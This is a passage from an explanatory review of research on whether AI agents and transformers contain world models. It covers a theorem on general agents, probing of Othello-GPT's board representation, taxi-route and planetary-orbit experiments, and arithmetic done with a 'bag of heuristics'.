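So even an agent with a high failure rate must know its world well if it has some success with very long goals. Rare outcomes are an exception. For P = 0.01, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit is 0.015. This is larger than P, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible.

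Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

An agent that pursues only goals it must reach with its next action does not need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, a perfect agent pushes, whether the probabilities of success are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.1. A second theorem confirms that an observer cannot infer useful limits on any of the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour.

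This leaves room for reactive agents, since responding well to each reading can be enough when a task doesn't require weighing chances over many steps. Nolfi's robot isn't strictly an example, because staying near the cylinder takes many steps. The theorem doesn't cover it because it has only one goal and can't be offered a choice between two. The proof also requires many goals, with n for each possible transition, where n is the depth. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so a depth of 50 requires about 100,000 goals.

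### What the theorem leaves open

A table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Anyone could work out the door's probability from the table, but looking up an action would not involve predicting what the door will do. The theorem therefore concerns information in the policy as a whole and does not imply that the agent has an internal state that represents the world. Such an agent could score zero on the measure R for the state of the world, because it sees that state in full.

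Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an agent uses its model, for example to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, on agents that adapt to changed environments, leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. Other researchers sometimes make bolder claims when citing the 2025 result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which is about training language models to predict how an agent's environment will respond, cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. The theorem supports the claim that such agents need information about their environment, but not that they need a separate part that makes predictions.

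In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on the present state and its goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals get deeper. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. A shopping agent has to get the login and checkout right, but it can succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever doesn't matter. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, and show that competence at goals built around a transition implies an accurate estimate of that transition alone. Their basic procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can be used to check an agent's knowledge of a familiar world but not to discover facts about an unfamiliar one.

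Other 2026 papers relax the remaining assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, and reduces the number of goals required. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average. Nayebi shows that when the agent can't see everything, its memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tested goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in and can learn about it only from their own experience, so whatever they know about it has to be in memory.

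The blind navigators are in a similar position. Two of them can be at the same coordinates in different houses, one facing a wall and the other an open door, and only their histories distinguish the two situations. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The navigators' poor memory for useless detours is at least consistent with this.

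### Boards inside game-playing transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn board games from lists of moves alone. The best-known example, Othello-GPT from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's discs, so whether a move is legal depends on the board position, which the network is never given.

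The researchers trained probes, simple models that predict a feature from a network's activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer were accurate, but linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, did poorly. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly, which is evidence of the second kind.

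*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc labelled "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next, so its colour depends on both the label and whose turn it is, a combination a linear probe can't compute. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well, and changing the activations along the directions they had found again changed the predicted moves. A failed probe can therefore mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. The successful probes found a record of the current position, which isn't a world model in the sense of predicting what an action will do.

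Studies of other networks support the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) decoded the board from a single-layer transformer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from a range of larger models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), OthelloGPT first updates its record of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an unsound model look sound, and cites an analysis that found Othello-GPT's model of the game fragmented.

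### Taxi routes from an incoherent map

A network can make good predictions while representing very little of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the state of the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

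The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Transformers learned from turn-by-turn directions, such as "east, north", between a given start and destination. One network trained on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Both almost always chose a turn that existed. Linear probes could read the current intersection from the first network in 91% of cases and from the second in 99%.

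The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The network should allow the same directions after either route. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test and the random-walk network 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained impossible streets, including some that would have needed flyovers. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional errors can't explain the result.

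Vafa and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, as when roadworks force a driver to take a detour. The table shows how often the complete route was still valid.

| Share of turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
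| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A network could fail on detours even when the current location could be decoded from it. But the random-walk network handled almost all detours despite its nonsensical map, so a low coherence score doesn't always predict failure. The score also depends on a threshold, since a turn counted as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises such thresholds and tests networks with deliberately difficult sequences instead.

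Training data had the same effect in Othello. A network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after some of its moves were forcibly changed, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players, like good drivers, encounter only a small share of the possible situations, so expert data contain few examples of the rest.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same further statements after two equivalent sets of clues. These scores date from 2024, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

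### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences to predict the positions of planets. The transformer did so almost perfectly, even for new solar systems. The paper then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

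This comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer could hardly have worked out a small planet's mass from its positions, since the mass has almost no effect on the orbit, while the comparison model received the mass as an input. Predicting orbits also doesn't require a law of force, as Kepler showed before Newton. Still, missing masses don't explain why the dependence on distance disappeared. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer had no ready-made law of gravity to apply to a new task, but weaker evidence that it had no organised model of orbits.

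The same study tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board position when they learn something new. The researchers gave every position a random label, fine-tuned each network on a few examples, and checked whether two games that led to the same position received the same label. The transformer gave matching labels in 70.3% of cases, no better than one without training on Othello (70.8%). Training on Othello did help the four other types of network.

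Networks fine-tuned to output the board itself often got some squares wrong, but the resulting board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. This is at least partly consistent with the earlier probe results, because a probe that is correct on 98% of squares, with independent errors, gets all 64 right only 27% of the time. The interventions show that the network uses its record of the board to choose moves, and the later tests suggest that this record is not much more accurate than choosing moves requires.

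### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each narrow down the answer. For example, it links one neuron to results in a certain range and to results with a certain pattern of digits.

For example, a model could combine such rules to add 147 and 85. One rule might favour results between 225 and 240, because the numbers are roughly 150 and 85. Another might favour results that end in 2, because 7 + 5 = 12. Only 232 satisfies both, although neither rule adds the two numbers. If the first rule were slightly off, the answer would probably be wrong by exactly ten, so the pattern of a model's mistakes can help show whether it works this way.

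Heuristics and an algorithm differ partly in degree. A set of rules that covered every range and every final digit correctly would always give the right sum. In practice, though, a model has to learn each rule separately, so correct answers on a test are weaker evidence that it will get other sums right. The paper's findings date from 2024, and newer models may calculate differently.

### Which study supplies which evidence

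| | Can someone decode the feature? | Does changing it change behaviour? | Does it support new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind navigators (Wijmans and colleagues) | Yes, a rough floor plan | Yes, in a second agent trained to use the memory | Yes, the return journey |
| Othello-GPT (2022 and 2023) | Yes, the board | Yes, the predicted moves | Not tested in these studies |
| Taxi routes (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) | Yes, the intersection | Not tested | Detours: no after shortest routes, mostly yes after random walks |
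| Orbits (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) | Not tested | Not tested | No, for forces |

The theorem of Richens and colleagues belongs mainly in the first column, except that the observer decodes the model from the agent's choices instead of its activations. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) takes this idea further with agents that learn how much reward to expect from each action. It recovers a model of the environment from those expectations, then trains new controllers entirely inside that model. One agent had learned only to move a simulated arm to given positions, but controllers trained in the model recovered from it were nearly optimal at reaching given velocities.

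This is evidence of the third kind, but it concerns the information in the model rather than the agent's ability to use it. The researchers extracted the model and put it to the new use themselves, as the second agent did with a blind navigator's memory. Giving the original agent a velocity goal directly would test whether it could use the same information by itself.
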